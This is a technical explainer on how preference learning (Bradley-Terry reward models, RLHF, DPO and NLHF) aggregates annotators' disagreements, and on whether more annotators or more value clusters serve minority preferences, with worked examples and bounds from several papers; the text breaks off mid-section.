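# Does preference learning serve minorities better with more annotators and more value clusters?

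## How models learn from annotators, and what "more diverse data" can mean

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. By then, the model can already write fluent text because it has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, but it has learned little about which of its possible answers people would rather read. To teach it this, developers show people, called annotators or labelers, two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model toward the kind of response they picked.

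A finished model serves far more people than it learned from, and some of them hold preferences that few annotators share. A natural remedy is to collect more diverse data, but "more diverse" can mean several things, which may not help a minority equally. Knowing how an annotator's choice between two responses changes a model helps explain why.

### From choices to scores

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark showing which one the annotator preferred. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives this as the minimum content of every pairwise preference dataset, so a dataset need not identify the annotator. Annotators often rank several responses at once, and a ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

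Most methods interpret these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, its reward, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

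A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score. Training adjusts it until the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the formula above, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 the average over the dataset. Usually everybody's pairs go into one pile. The result is a pooled reward model: one model for all annotators, with no information on who gave which answer.

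Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 70 pick A. The loss on that pair is lowest when A leads B by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which the formula converts back to 70%. So the pooled model can record the split quite accurately. But the lead would be the same whether each person picks A 70% of the time or 70 people always pick A and 30 never do.

The next step uses the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses with high scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. In its basic form the objective is

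$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the language model could wander off to odd responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

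### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For the 70-to-30 pair, if the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best model writes them in the ratio 70 to 30 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it writes A nearly 4,800 times for every B, so almost every user gets A even though only 70% of annotators preferred it.

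The solution also works in reverse. Given a trained model and its starting point, one can solve for the reward that would have produced it, which is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry looks only at differences between two responses to one prompt, that extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

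Each training step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The loss is still based on the Bradley-Terry model, and it still pools all annotators' preferences because it has no term for who gave them.

The expression inside σ is the reward margin. It starts at zero and becomes positive once training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, count a preference as correctly learned when its margin is positive. This standard is fairly lenient. If the starting model was 100 times likelier to write the rejected response than the preferred one, and training reduces that to 25 times, the preference counts as learned even though the model will still write the rejected response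 far more often.

### Four quantities that can grow

Imagine a developer with money for 12,000 answers. Forty people could give 300 each, or 12,000 people could give one each. Or 1,200 people could give ten each, arranged so that ten different people judge every pair. All three datasets have 12,000 rows, and a developer could describe any of them as diverse if the prompts covered enough ground. At least four quantities are in play:

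- The number of annotators. More people means a better chance that someone with an unusual preference is among them at all.
- The number of answers per annotator. One answer reveals almost nothing about a person, while a few hundred can show what sets them apart from the rest.
- The number of value clusters. A value cluster is a set of preference pairs that express the same value, such as risk aversion or politeness.
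- The number of annotator groups who disagree about the same pair. A group here is a set of annotators with a common demographic trait or a common pattern of preferences.

Real datasets differ sharply in these respects. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fitting reward models to individual users, uses a set of Reddit summaries in which 40 workers each labelled about 4,000 pairs. MultiPref, a dataset of conversations, has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs. Methods that need many labels from each person can use the Reddit data, but studying disagreement on a single pair requires a dataset like MultiPref.

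Value clusters are the easiest of the four to misread, because they group statements but the name suggests groups of people. In the persona statements that Im and Li use as an example, each persona is a trait, such as "risk-averse", with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. The model is asked whether a statement is something it would say. The preferred answer is "Yes" for a statement about playing it safe and "No" for one about enjoying large risks.

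Two imaginary annotators, Ana and Ben, are both cautious with money and both like polite replies. Their answers about risk form one value cluster and their answers about politeness form another. If they also answer questions about twenty more values and agree on all of them, the dataset has 22 clusters but still only two people and no minority. Then Carla joins, who likes taking risks with money. She reads the same statements about risk and gives the opposite answers. One could label her answers as a new cluster called "risk-seeking", but every pair in it would contradict a pair already in the data, unlike the pairs in the politeness cluster. She may still agree with Ana and Ben about politeness, so whether she belongs in their group depends on the value.

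### New prompts, new people and the worst-served group

A reward model generalises when it correctly predicts preferences that were not in its training data. These may be the preferences of its original annotators on new prompts, or those of people who gave it no training data. A dataset with thousands of answers from a handful of annotators may prepare the model well for new prompts from those annotators but poorly for new people.

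Bose and colleagues randomly divided 1,286 people from PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries, into two halves and trained a pooled Bradley-Terry model on one. The model correctly predicted 64.0% of new choices by people in the training half and 61.0% of choices by people in the other. On the Reddit summaries, with 20 workers on each side and 100 training pairs per worker, it scored 60.0% for both groups. These small gaps are limited evidence that the model works well for new people. A pooled model can't treat people differently, so it has little accuracy to lose when the people change, and random guessing would score 50%. The random division also ensures that the new people resemble the old ones, so the test can't show how the model would do in a population that the dataset never reached.

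Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for a minority falls. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and a reward model predicts 80% of the majority's choices and 50% of the minority's. Its average accuracy is 77%. If training on more data, mostly from the majority, changes these figures to 84% and 40%, the average rises to 79.6%, but the model now predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Measuring accuracy for the worst-served group would reveal this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, suggest a related measure, minority regret, which is how much a minority loses compared with having a model aligned to its own preferences.

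### The InstructGPT test

While developing InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of whether reward models generalise to people outside their training data. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and Scale AI and divided them into five groups. They then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices of labelers in their training data and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of the labelers left out.

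A loss of under three points is small, and the researchers took it as evidence that their models had not overfitted to the training labelers. They also hired more labelers without screening them, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

The test is much weaker evidence about a population. The researchers chose the original team partly for its agreement with their own rankings and judgments of sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. People with unusual views on what counts as offensive were therefore less likely to be selected, and so less likely to appear in either the training groups or the held-out group. Even if the 40 team members had been a random sample, there would have been about a 45% chance that none of them belonged to a given minority making up 2% of the population.

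Even within the team, two labelers agreed on a comparison only 72.6% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every comparison, about 16% of answers would go against the majority. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and split almost evenly on the rest, it would be about 27%. The dataset can't be used to identify which comparisons they disagreed on, because most had only one labeler, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the model. They also doubted that the average labeler's preference was always the right target, and suggested that for text that affects a minority group, the answers of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

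Later datasets draw on much wider pools of annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries.

### Disagreement as information

For a long time, dataset builders treated disagreement between annotators as a quality problem, and either took a majority vote or threw the pair out. The first public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, left out the examples with high disagreement.

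Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' choices. By their definition, which excludes ties and mild differences, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common cause, present in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one example, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may notice and others miss, played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

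More data affects noise and disagreement differently. Shen and colleagues imitated noise by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 30% of pairs. In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and base model, the reward model kept at least 88% of its original accuracy. Random mistakes have no consistent direction, so with enough pairs the model can still learn the majority answer.

That robustness works against minorities. If 30% of annotators sincerely reverse the majority's choice, a pooled reward model receives much the same data as if someone had swapped 30% of the labels at random, and it overrides these people for the same reason that it overrides mistakes. The comparison is not exact, because real minorities disagree about particular subjects, while random swaps are spread across all subjects. A model could in principle learn the pattern in a minority's answers, but a dataset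 that keeps one anonymous answer per pair has discarded most of the information needed to find it.

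## One reward model for people who disagree: what more data cannot repair

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways, A and B. Of its users, 80% prefer A, each by a reward difference of 0.5, and the other 20% prefer B, each by a difference of 4. If every user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, a member of the majority picks A with probability σ(0.5), or 62.2%, and a member of the minority picks it with probability σ(−4), or 1.8%. A random annotator from this population therefore picks A with probability

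$$0.8 \times 0.622 + 0.2 \times 0.018 = 0.502$$

If the answers are anonymous, this one figure is all that a pooled reward model can learn about the pair. Its loss is lowest when it scores A about 0.006 above B, so it ranks A first. Yet B's average reward is higher by 0.4. Each majority user gets 0.5 more from A, which averages to 0.4 across the whole population, while each minority user gets 4 more from B, which averages to 0.8.

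The two sets of scores would produce very different language models. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty for drifting from it is 0.1, training on the pooled scores would yield a model that writes A about 1.06 times as often as B. Training on the average rewards would yield one that writes B about 55 times as often as A.

The error comes from the shape of the logistic function. A difference of 4 is eight times as large as a difference of 0.5, but it moves the choice only about four times as far from an even split (48 percentage points compared with 12). The majority is also four times as large as the minority, so the two sides almost cancel.

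### Ten times as many annotators

With a small sample, which response the pooled model ranks first depends largely on chance. If 1,000 annotators judge the pair once each, the chance that A comes out ahead is about 54%. With 10,000 annotators it is 62%, with 100,000 it is 84%, and with a million it is 99.9%. More annotators from the same population make the estimate of 0.502 more precise, which only reduces the chance of ranking B first by accident. Adding preference pairs about other values that don't conflict with this one would not change the 0.502.

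The ranking flips when the minority supplies about 20.3% of the answers, or 2,026 in 10,000 instead of 2,000. Average reward favours B once the minority exceeds 11.1% of users. Between those two shares, the pooled model ranks the response with the lower average reward higher, even when the dataset is perfectly representative.

Weighting the minority's answers more heavily could correct a sampling error. If the minority made up 20% of users but only 12% of annotators, for instance, the corrected figure would be 0.502, with A still first. To put B first, the developer has to count minority users for more than their share of the population. There may be good reasons to do so, such as how much these users stand to lose, but they are reasons of fairness rather than sampling. The InstructGPT team suggested that labelers from an affected group might deserve more weight, which would be a choice of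 this kind.

The dataset also doesn't show when extra weight is appropriate. In another population, every user might prefer A by 0.006. Their anonymous answers would also split 50.2 to 49.8, and a developer who gave extra weight to the people who picked B would serve everyone the response they like slightly less.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

When there are more than two responses, a response's pooled score also depends on which others annotators compared it with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean in that case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

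A pooled Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of winning against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

If each annotator always picks the response they like better, their contribution to a response's Borda count is its percentile in their own ranking. A response that someone ranks first out of ten counts the same whether they find it slightly better than the second or far better. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled model learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but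 some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

Disagreement doesn't always cause such errors. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next. Minority preferences rarely meet these conditions, because they tend to concentrate on particular subjects. The pooled model can get part of the ranking wrong even when most annotators choose the response with higher average utility on every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a constructed case.

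The insensitivity to strong preferences can also be useful, because without it a small group with extreme views could dictate the model's behaviour, which Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves describe as potentially dangerous. But under Borda count, annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for example by marking down their favourite's strongest rival.

### Distortion

How much average utility can such errors cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this with a measure from the theory of voting. A method's distortion is the best average utility that any single model could give the users, divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst possible population:

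$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under method } f}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had. The ratio is taken in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, so a shortage of data does not affect it.

In their setting, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The temperature β controls how reliably people choose what they prefer, and is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model in RLHF and DPO. At β = 0 everyone picks at random, and at β = 4.6 a user comparing their most and least favourite responses makes the wrong choice 1% of the time.

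One quantity appears in nearly all the results:

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

D(β) is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β). Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF, achieves exactly D(β).

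NLHF estimates how often users prefer one response to another for each pair of responses, without giving individual responses scores. It then treats choosing a model as a two-player game. Each player proposes a response, or a random mixture of several, and wins if a random user prefers their proposal. The method outputs the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat more than half the time.

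RLHF has a worse guarantee, and DPO shares it because both methods fit the same Bradley-Terry loss. If the model is free to move as far from its starting point as it likes, their distortion is at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for NLHF. Putting β = 4.6 into the formulas of Gölz and colleagues gives these worst cases:

| Method | Free to write any response | Must stay near the starting model |
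|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | between 3.1 and 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

The opening example fits this framework if β is 4. The minority then has utility 1 for B and 0 for A, and the majority has 0.125 for A and 0 for B. Average utility is 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, so a model that always writes A has a ratio of 2, and D(4) is 2.07. NLHF would do no better on this pair, because A wins 50.2% of comparisons and, with only two responses, the winning strategy is to propose A every time. NLHF's advantage over RLHF appears only with three or more responses.

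The ratio depends on an assumption about where zero lies. If majority users got an additional 0.5 from each response, the same choice would lose 17% of the achievable average instead of half. The framework also assumes that β is the same for everyone, so it treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. The minority in the example counts as caring eight times as much because its members pick B so reliably. People who care deeply but answer carelessly would be counted as lukewarm, like the majority.

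### Why unlimited comparisons are not enough

The proof starts from the mismatch in the opening example. Average utility is linear in each person's utility, but the probability that a person chooses one response over another follows an S-shaped curve in the utility difference. If that probability were also linear, win rates would convert exactly into differences in average utility, and enough comparisons would reveal the best response.

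Gölz and colleagues bound the curve with straight lines of two slopes. One is the curve's slope at its centre, where people are nearly indifferent. The other is the slope of a line from the centre to the point where the utility difference is largest. At β = 4 the slopes are 1 and 0.48, and their ratio, D(4), is 2.07. So the same total utility can move the win rate up to 2.07 times as much when it comes as small gains for many people rather than large gains for a few.

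By construction, NLHF's output wins at least half the time, on average, against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. Two responses that tie in votes can differ in average utility by at most a factor of D(β), so NLHF's output falls short of the best response by at most that factor. RLHF's output, the Borda winner, may not tie with the best response, because a Borda count measures a response against the whole field. The argument for RLHF therefore compares the winner with the field, then the field with the best response. Each comparison contributes a factor of D(β), which gives a bound of D(β)².

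Gölz and colleagues show that no method can do better by constructing a population similar to the one in the opening example. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The majority gets a small utility from every other response and nothing from the special one. The minority's size is chosen so that every pair splits exactly 50 to 50. Every comparison is then a fair coin toss, whichever response is special, so an algorithm can only guess which one it is. Yet the special response's average utility is up to D(β) times that of the others.

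Adding annotators is different from collecting more answers from each annotator. In the bounds for finite datasets, one error term shrinks as the number of annotators grows, but the factor D(β) stays the same. Collecting several answers from each annotator might reveal the special response. Someone who picks it over one rival is somewhat more likely than not to pick it over the next (about 62% with the numbers of the opening example), and this pattern might become detectable over many annotators. RLHF and NLHF don't use such patterns, and Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to both methods when each user answers several times.

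### When the model must stay near its starting point

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model can make matters worse, as a small example shows. Let β be 4.6 and let there be three responses:

- The majority, 96.5% of users, has utility 1 for C, 0.22 for A and 0 for B.
- The minority, 3.5% of users, has utility 1 for B and 0 for the other two.

Suppose nearly all comparisons in the dataset involve C. B beats C 4.4% of the time, because of the minority, and A beats C 4.3% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A. About 71% of users would choose A over B in a direct comparison, but the dataset contains too few of these comparisons to change the ranking.

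As long as the model can write C, the order of A and B does no harm. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty keeps it from learning to, which leaves only A and B. RLHF then favors B, whose average utility is 0.035, over A, whose average utility is 0.21, six times as high. In the version of Gölz and colleagues, this factor grows exponentially with β. NLHF avoids the loss because its opponent must also stay near the starting model, so the comparison between A and B decides the game.

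Here the majority loses. Distortion measures the loss of average utility but not how that loss is distributed, so a method with low distortion isn't necessarily good for minorities.

The example also needs training comparisons that look very different from what the model writes, with A and B each making up no more than about one in 500 of the sampled responses. Many developers sample their comparisons from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares one author with the original paper, focuses on the mismatch between training comparisons and model output and analyses RLHF with a cap on the rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". The exponential bound proves that a disaster is possible but does not show how often one happens.

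### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of possible rewards for each response. A response that everyone finds acceptable and one that people either love or hate may have the same average reward, but the second would have a much wider distribution. One version of their method learns a mean and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several reward levels.

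The mean-and-variance model was tested on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model trained on the helpfulness half, and 77% when it trained on the harmlessness half. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that the annotators' judgments depended on something the model couldn't observe.

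The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The distributional models initially did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. They improved only when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, a cautious rule that reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. Modeling the distribution made this rule possible, but the researchers still had to choose it. The hidden context was an instruction to the annotators, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about minorities.

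A cautious rule could help the minority in the opening example, since B is only slightly worse for the majority, while A is much worse for the minority. But the distribution is hard to learn. On a single pair, a mean-and-variance model has only the figure of 0.502 to fit. It can fit this with a small difference in means and a small spread, or with a large difference and a large spread, and A has the higher mean either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

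Preference labels lack evidence of how strongly annotators feel. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. They prove that, if rewards follow a bell curve, these labels are enough to determine both the mean and the variance. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the method could still miss preferences that those models don't share. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long annotators take to choose as another clue to the strength of their preferences.

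### Which compromises can be ranked

If some users want A and others want B, a single model will disappoint somebody, whether it is trained with RLHF, NLHF or any other method. Distortion already allows for this, because its benchmark is the best that a single model could do. For example, when two equally large groups each value only their own favourite, any single model gives an average utility of one half, so its distortion is 1.

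A single reward model has to compromise when users disagree, but ranking one response above another that every user prefers is a mistake on any view of fairness. A pooled reward model that can give any response any score never makes this mistake, because the better response wins more often against every rival. Real reward models are less flexible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues in which a Bradley-Terry model with rewards linear in a few features ranks the unanimously worse response higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that makes this mistake less often.

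Under the theory, NLHF is also better than RLHF for anyone who cares about the worst case for average utility, or who thinks a response that beats every other head to head should win. An unconstrained NLHF model always chooses that response if one exists, while Borda count may not.

More data cannot settle whether average utility is the right goal. Suppose the minority in the opening example made up 10% of users instead of 20%. Average utility would be 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B. A method with no distortion would serve A, and each minority user would lose eight times as much as each majority user gained. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness as an open question.

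Much of the conflict disappears if the model knows something about the user. For two groups with opposite favourites, a model that could tell them apart would raise average utility from one half to 1. Developers can train one reward model per group, but people often belong to several groups at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to overlapping groups, using one comparison per person. The method achieves the factor D(β) for every group simultaneously, and a factor close to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite that the model is free to serve. In an experiment that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF.

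More annotators do help here, because the model knows which group each of them belongs to. The error for a group depends on how many of its members took part. If recruitment is random, it takes about 50 annotators to get one from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

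## The logarithmic law for value clusters in DPO

A preference dataset can be hard to learn from even when its annotators all agree, because it may cover many values. Ana and Ben, the imaginary annotators who always agree, could add a hundred more values to their dataset, and a single model would have to learn them all. Does each new value make the model worse at the ones it already had?

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) answers this question for DPO with a theorem. The paper is a revision of *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* with a much stronger bound. Under its conditions, the number of preference pairs needed per value grows only logarithmically with the number of values. The conditions are strict, though, and one of them produces most of the guarantee that, from the bound, seems to come from the data.

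### Values as directions

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, called the prompt's embedding, which its final layer uses to score each possible next word. Im and Li treat embeddings as points in a space with d dimensions. In the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models they use in their experiments, d is 4,096.

In their data model each of K values has its own direction in this space. Statements that fit "risk-averse" lie on one side and statements that don't fit lie on the other. The embedding of a statement about value i follows a bell curve in every dimension:

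$$g(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(b \pm c_i,\ v^2 I_d)$$

The vector c_i has length 1 and points in the direction of the value. It takes a plus sign for statements that fit the value and a minus sign for the rest. The vector b, of length l_b, is common to all statements, which makes sense if they all use the same prompt template. The number v measures how far the statements in each of these two groups scatter around the group's centre. The value directions are at right angles to one another and to b.

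The training data contain Q preference pairs from each side of each of the K values, for a total of N = 2KQ. Each response is a single word, and all pairs on one side of a value have the same preferred word and the same rejected word, such as "Yes" over "No". Two values may share one response word but not both. Z is the number of times the most common word appears among the responses.

### How one preference pair moves another

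One-word responses give the reward margin a simple form. The final layer computes word scores by multiplying the embedding by a matrix W, and the difference in log-probability between two words is just the difference between their scores. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the margin of pair j is

$$r_j = \beta\,\delta_j^\top (W - W_0)\, g(x_j)$$

where δ_j is a list with one entry for each word the model knows: 1 for the preferred word, −1 for the rejected word and zero for all the others.

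Training changes W a little at each step. The contribution of pair i is proportional to

$$\sigma(-r_i)\,\delta_i\, g(x_i)^\top$$

The factor σ(−r_i) starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair, so pairs that it has already learned well have less pull. To find the effect on pair j, Im and Li put this change in W into the formula for r_j and add up the contributions of all N pairs. With training treated as a continuous process, the result is

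$$\tau \frac{dr_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\ \underbrace{\delta_j^\top \delta_i}_{\text{preference sharing}}\ \underbrace{g(x_i)^\top g(x_j)}_{\text{embedding correlation}}$$

where τ sets the pace of training (a larger τ means slower change).

So two factors determine how much one pair affects another. Preference sharing is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred and rejected words, −2 if the words are reversed, 1 or −1 if the pairs have one word in common, and 0 if they have none. Embedding correlation is the dot product of the two embeddings. It is large and positive for statements close together in the space, and zero for statements at right angles. Here are the values for l_b = 0.5, leaving out random scatter:

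| Pair i, compared with pair j | Preference sharing | Embedding correlation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value, same side | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Same value, opposite side | −2 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Different value, one word in common | 1 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 or −0.25 |
| Different value, no word in common | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Training on a statement about enjoying large risks therefore helps the model learn one about playing it safe. The two statements have opposite preferred answers and opposite positions along the value's direction, so the minus signs cancel.

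To find how fast a pair's margin grows, we add up the contributions from all pairs with the same value and divide by N = 2KQ. At the start of training, Q of these pairs contribute 2.5 each and the other Q contribute 1.5 each, all weighted by one half, so the total is 2Q and the growth rate is 1/K. With ten values in the dataset, each margin starts to grow a tenth as fast as it would with one, because the loss averages over all pairs and each value accounts for only a tenth of every training step.

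The same formula also describes the margin of a statement that was not in the training data. That margin depends on how the statement's embedding and preferred answer relate to those of the training pairs, so a result about training can extend to new prompts.

### The two theorems

Both theorems assume the data model above, with only the final layer in training, and four further conditions:

- The common component has a length l_b between 1/4 and 1/2.
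- Z is at most 1/(4l_b²), which allows 4 when l_b is 1/4 but only 1 when it is 1/2.
- The space has at most 5Q dimensions.
- The width v is at most 1/(32√Q).

The appendix also contains a more general version, which allows a width of up to 1/(4√Q) but gives weaker numbers at that width.

One theorem concerns the training data. With high probability, every training margin is positive at the time

$$\tau_1 = \frac{N \tau \log 3}{10\, Q \beta^2} = \frac{K \tau \log 3}{5\, \beta^2}$$

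and lies between (log 3)/40, or about 0.03, and log 3, or about 1.10. The second form of the equation follows from N = 2KQ. It shows that the training time needed is proportional to the number of values and doesn't depend on the amount of data per value. The analysis stops at log 3 because up to that point each pair keeps at least half of its initial pull, so the margins grow almost in a straight line.

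The other theorem concerns new statements from the same K values. At the same moment in training, the share of them with a margin of zero or below is at most

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

A new statement gets a positive margin unless its random scatter lines up unusually well with that of some training statement. The proof bounds the probability of this by adding up the tiny probabilities for each training statement, so the bound is proportional to K. But the bound falls exponentially with Q, so a roughly fixed increase in Q is enough to offset each tenfold increase in K.

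The theorem gives an average over all values, but the proof derives the same bound for a new statement from each value separately. The average therefore can't hide a value that the model has failed to learn. This is a strength for the question of minorities, but it depends on all values having the same amount of data and the same width.

### How much data the bound asks for

The following figures are arithmetic from the bound and do not appear in the paper. They show the smallest Q that brings the bound down to 5%:

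| Values (K) | Pairs per side (Q) | Total pairs (N = 2KQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2,216,000 |

Going from 10 values to 1,000 raises the data per value by 26%, so the total grows by a factor of 126 instead of 100, in proportion to K log K.

Adding an eleventh value to a dataset of ten would raise the number of pairs the bound requires per side from 880 to 885. The total would rise by 1,870 pairs, of which 1,770 would be about the new value and only 100 about the other ten. If a minority cares about something the dataset has left out, and nobody else objects, covering it therefore requires almost no extra data on the other values.

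The trade-off is harsher when the total number of pairs is fixed, because adding values leaves fewer pairs for each. With 20,000 pairs spread over ten values, Q is 1,000 and the bound on the error is 0.4%. With the same pairs spread over twenty values, Q is 500 and the bound is about 14,900%, which guarantees nothing. The bound always changes this abruptly. For ten values, it stays above 100% until Q reaches 728, and another 152 pairs per side bring it down to 5%.

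These numbers leave out the chance that the training data themselves are unlucky. Both theorems hold only with a certain probability, and the appendix gives a formula for it. At the largest permitted Z, which is 4, and the largest permitted width, one part of the limit on the failure probability is

$$36\,K Q^2 e^{-Q/144}$$

With ten values and Q = 880, this comes to about 620,000. A limit on a probability is useful only below 1, so at this Q the theorem doesn't establish that its conclusion ever holds. Getting this part below 5% takes about 3,640 pairs per side for ten values, 4,000 for a hundred and 4,360 for a thousand. The rest of the formula contains a constant that Im and Li don't specify, but the exponent there also grows in proportion to Q unless the constant is extremely small. The data requirement therefore still grows logarithmically with the number of values, but it is roughly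 four times as large.

In the 2024 version, the exponent for the failure probability contained the square root of Q, so Q would have had to grow with the square of log K. The bound on the error was even weaker, at 2KQ² exp(−Q^{1/4}/6), and would have required about nine billion pairs per side for ten values and an error of 5%. The data model and DPO were the same in both versions. The proof and its conditions changed, so neither nine billion nor 880 is an estimate of how much data DPO needs.

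### Tighter clusters instead of more data

The condition on the width v matters most of the four. It requires v to shrink in proportion to 1/√Q as Q grows. A developer who collects more statements about risk will get more points from the same cloud, but the cloud won't become narrower.

The general form of the bound shows how much depends on this:

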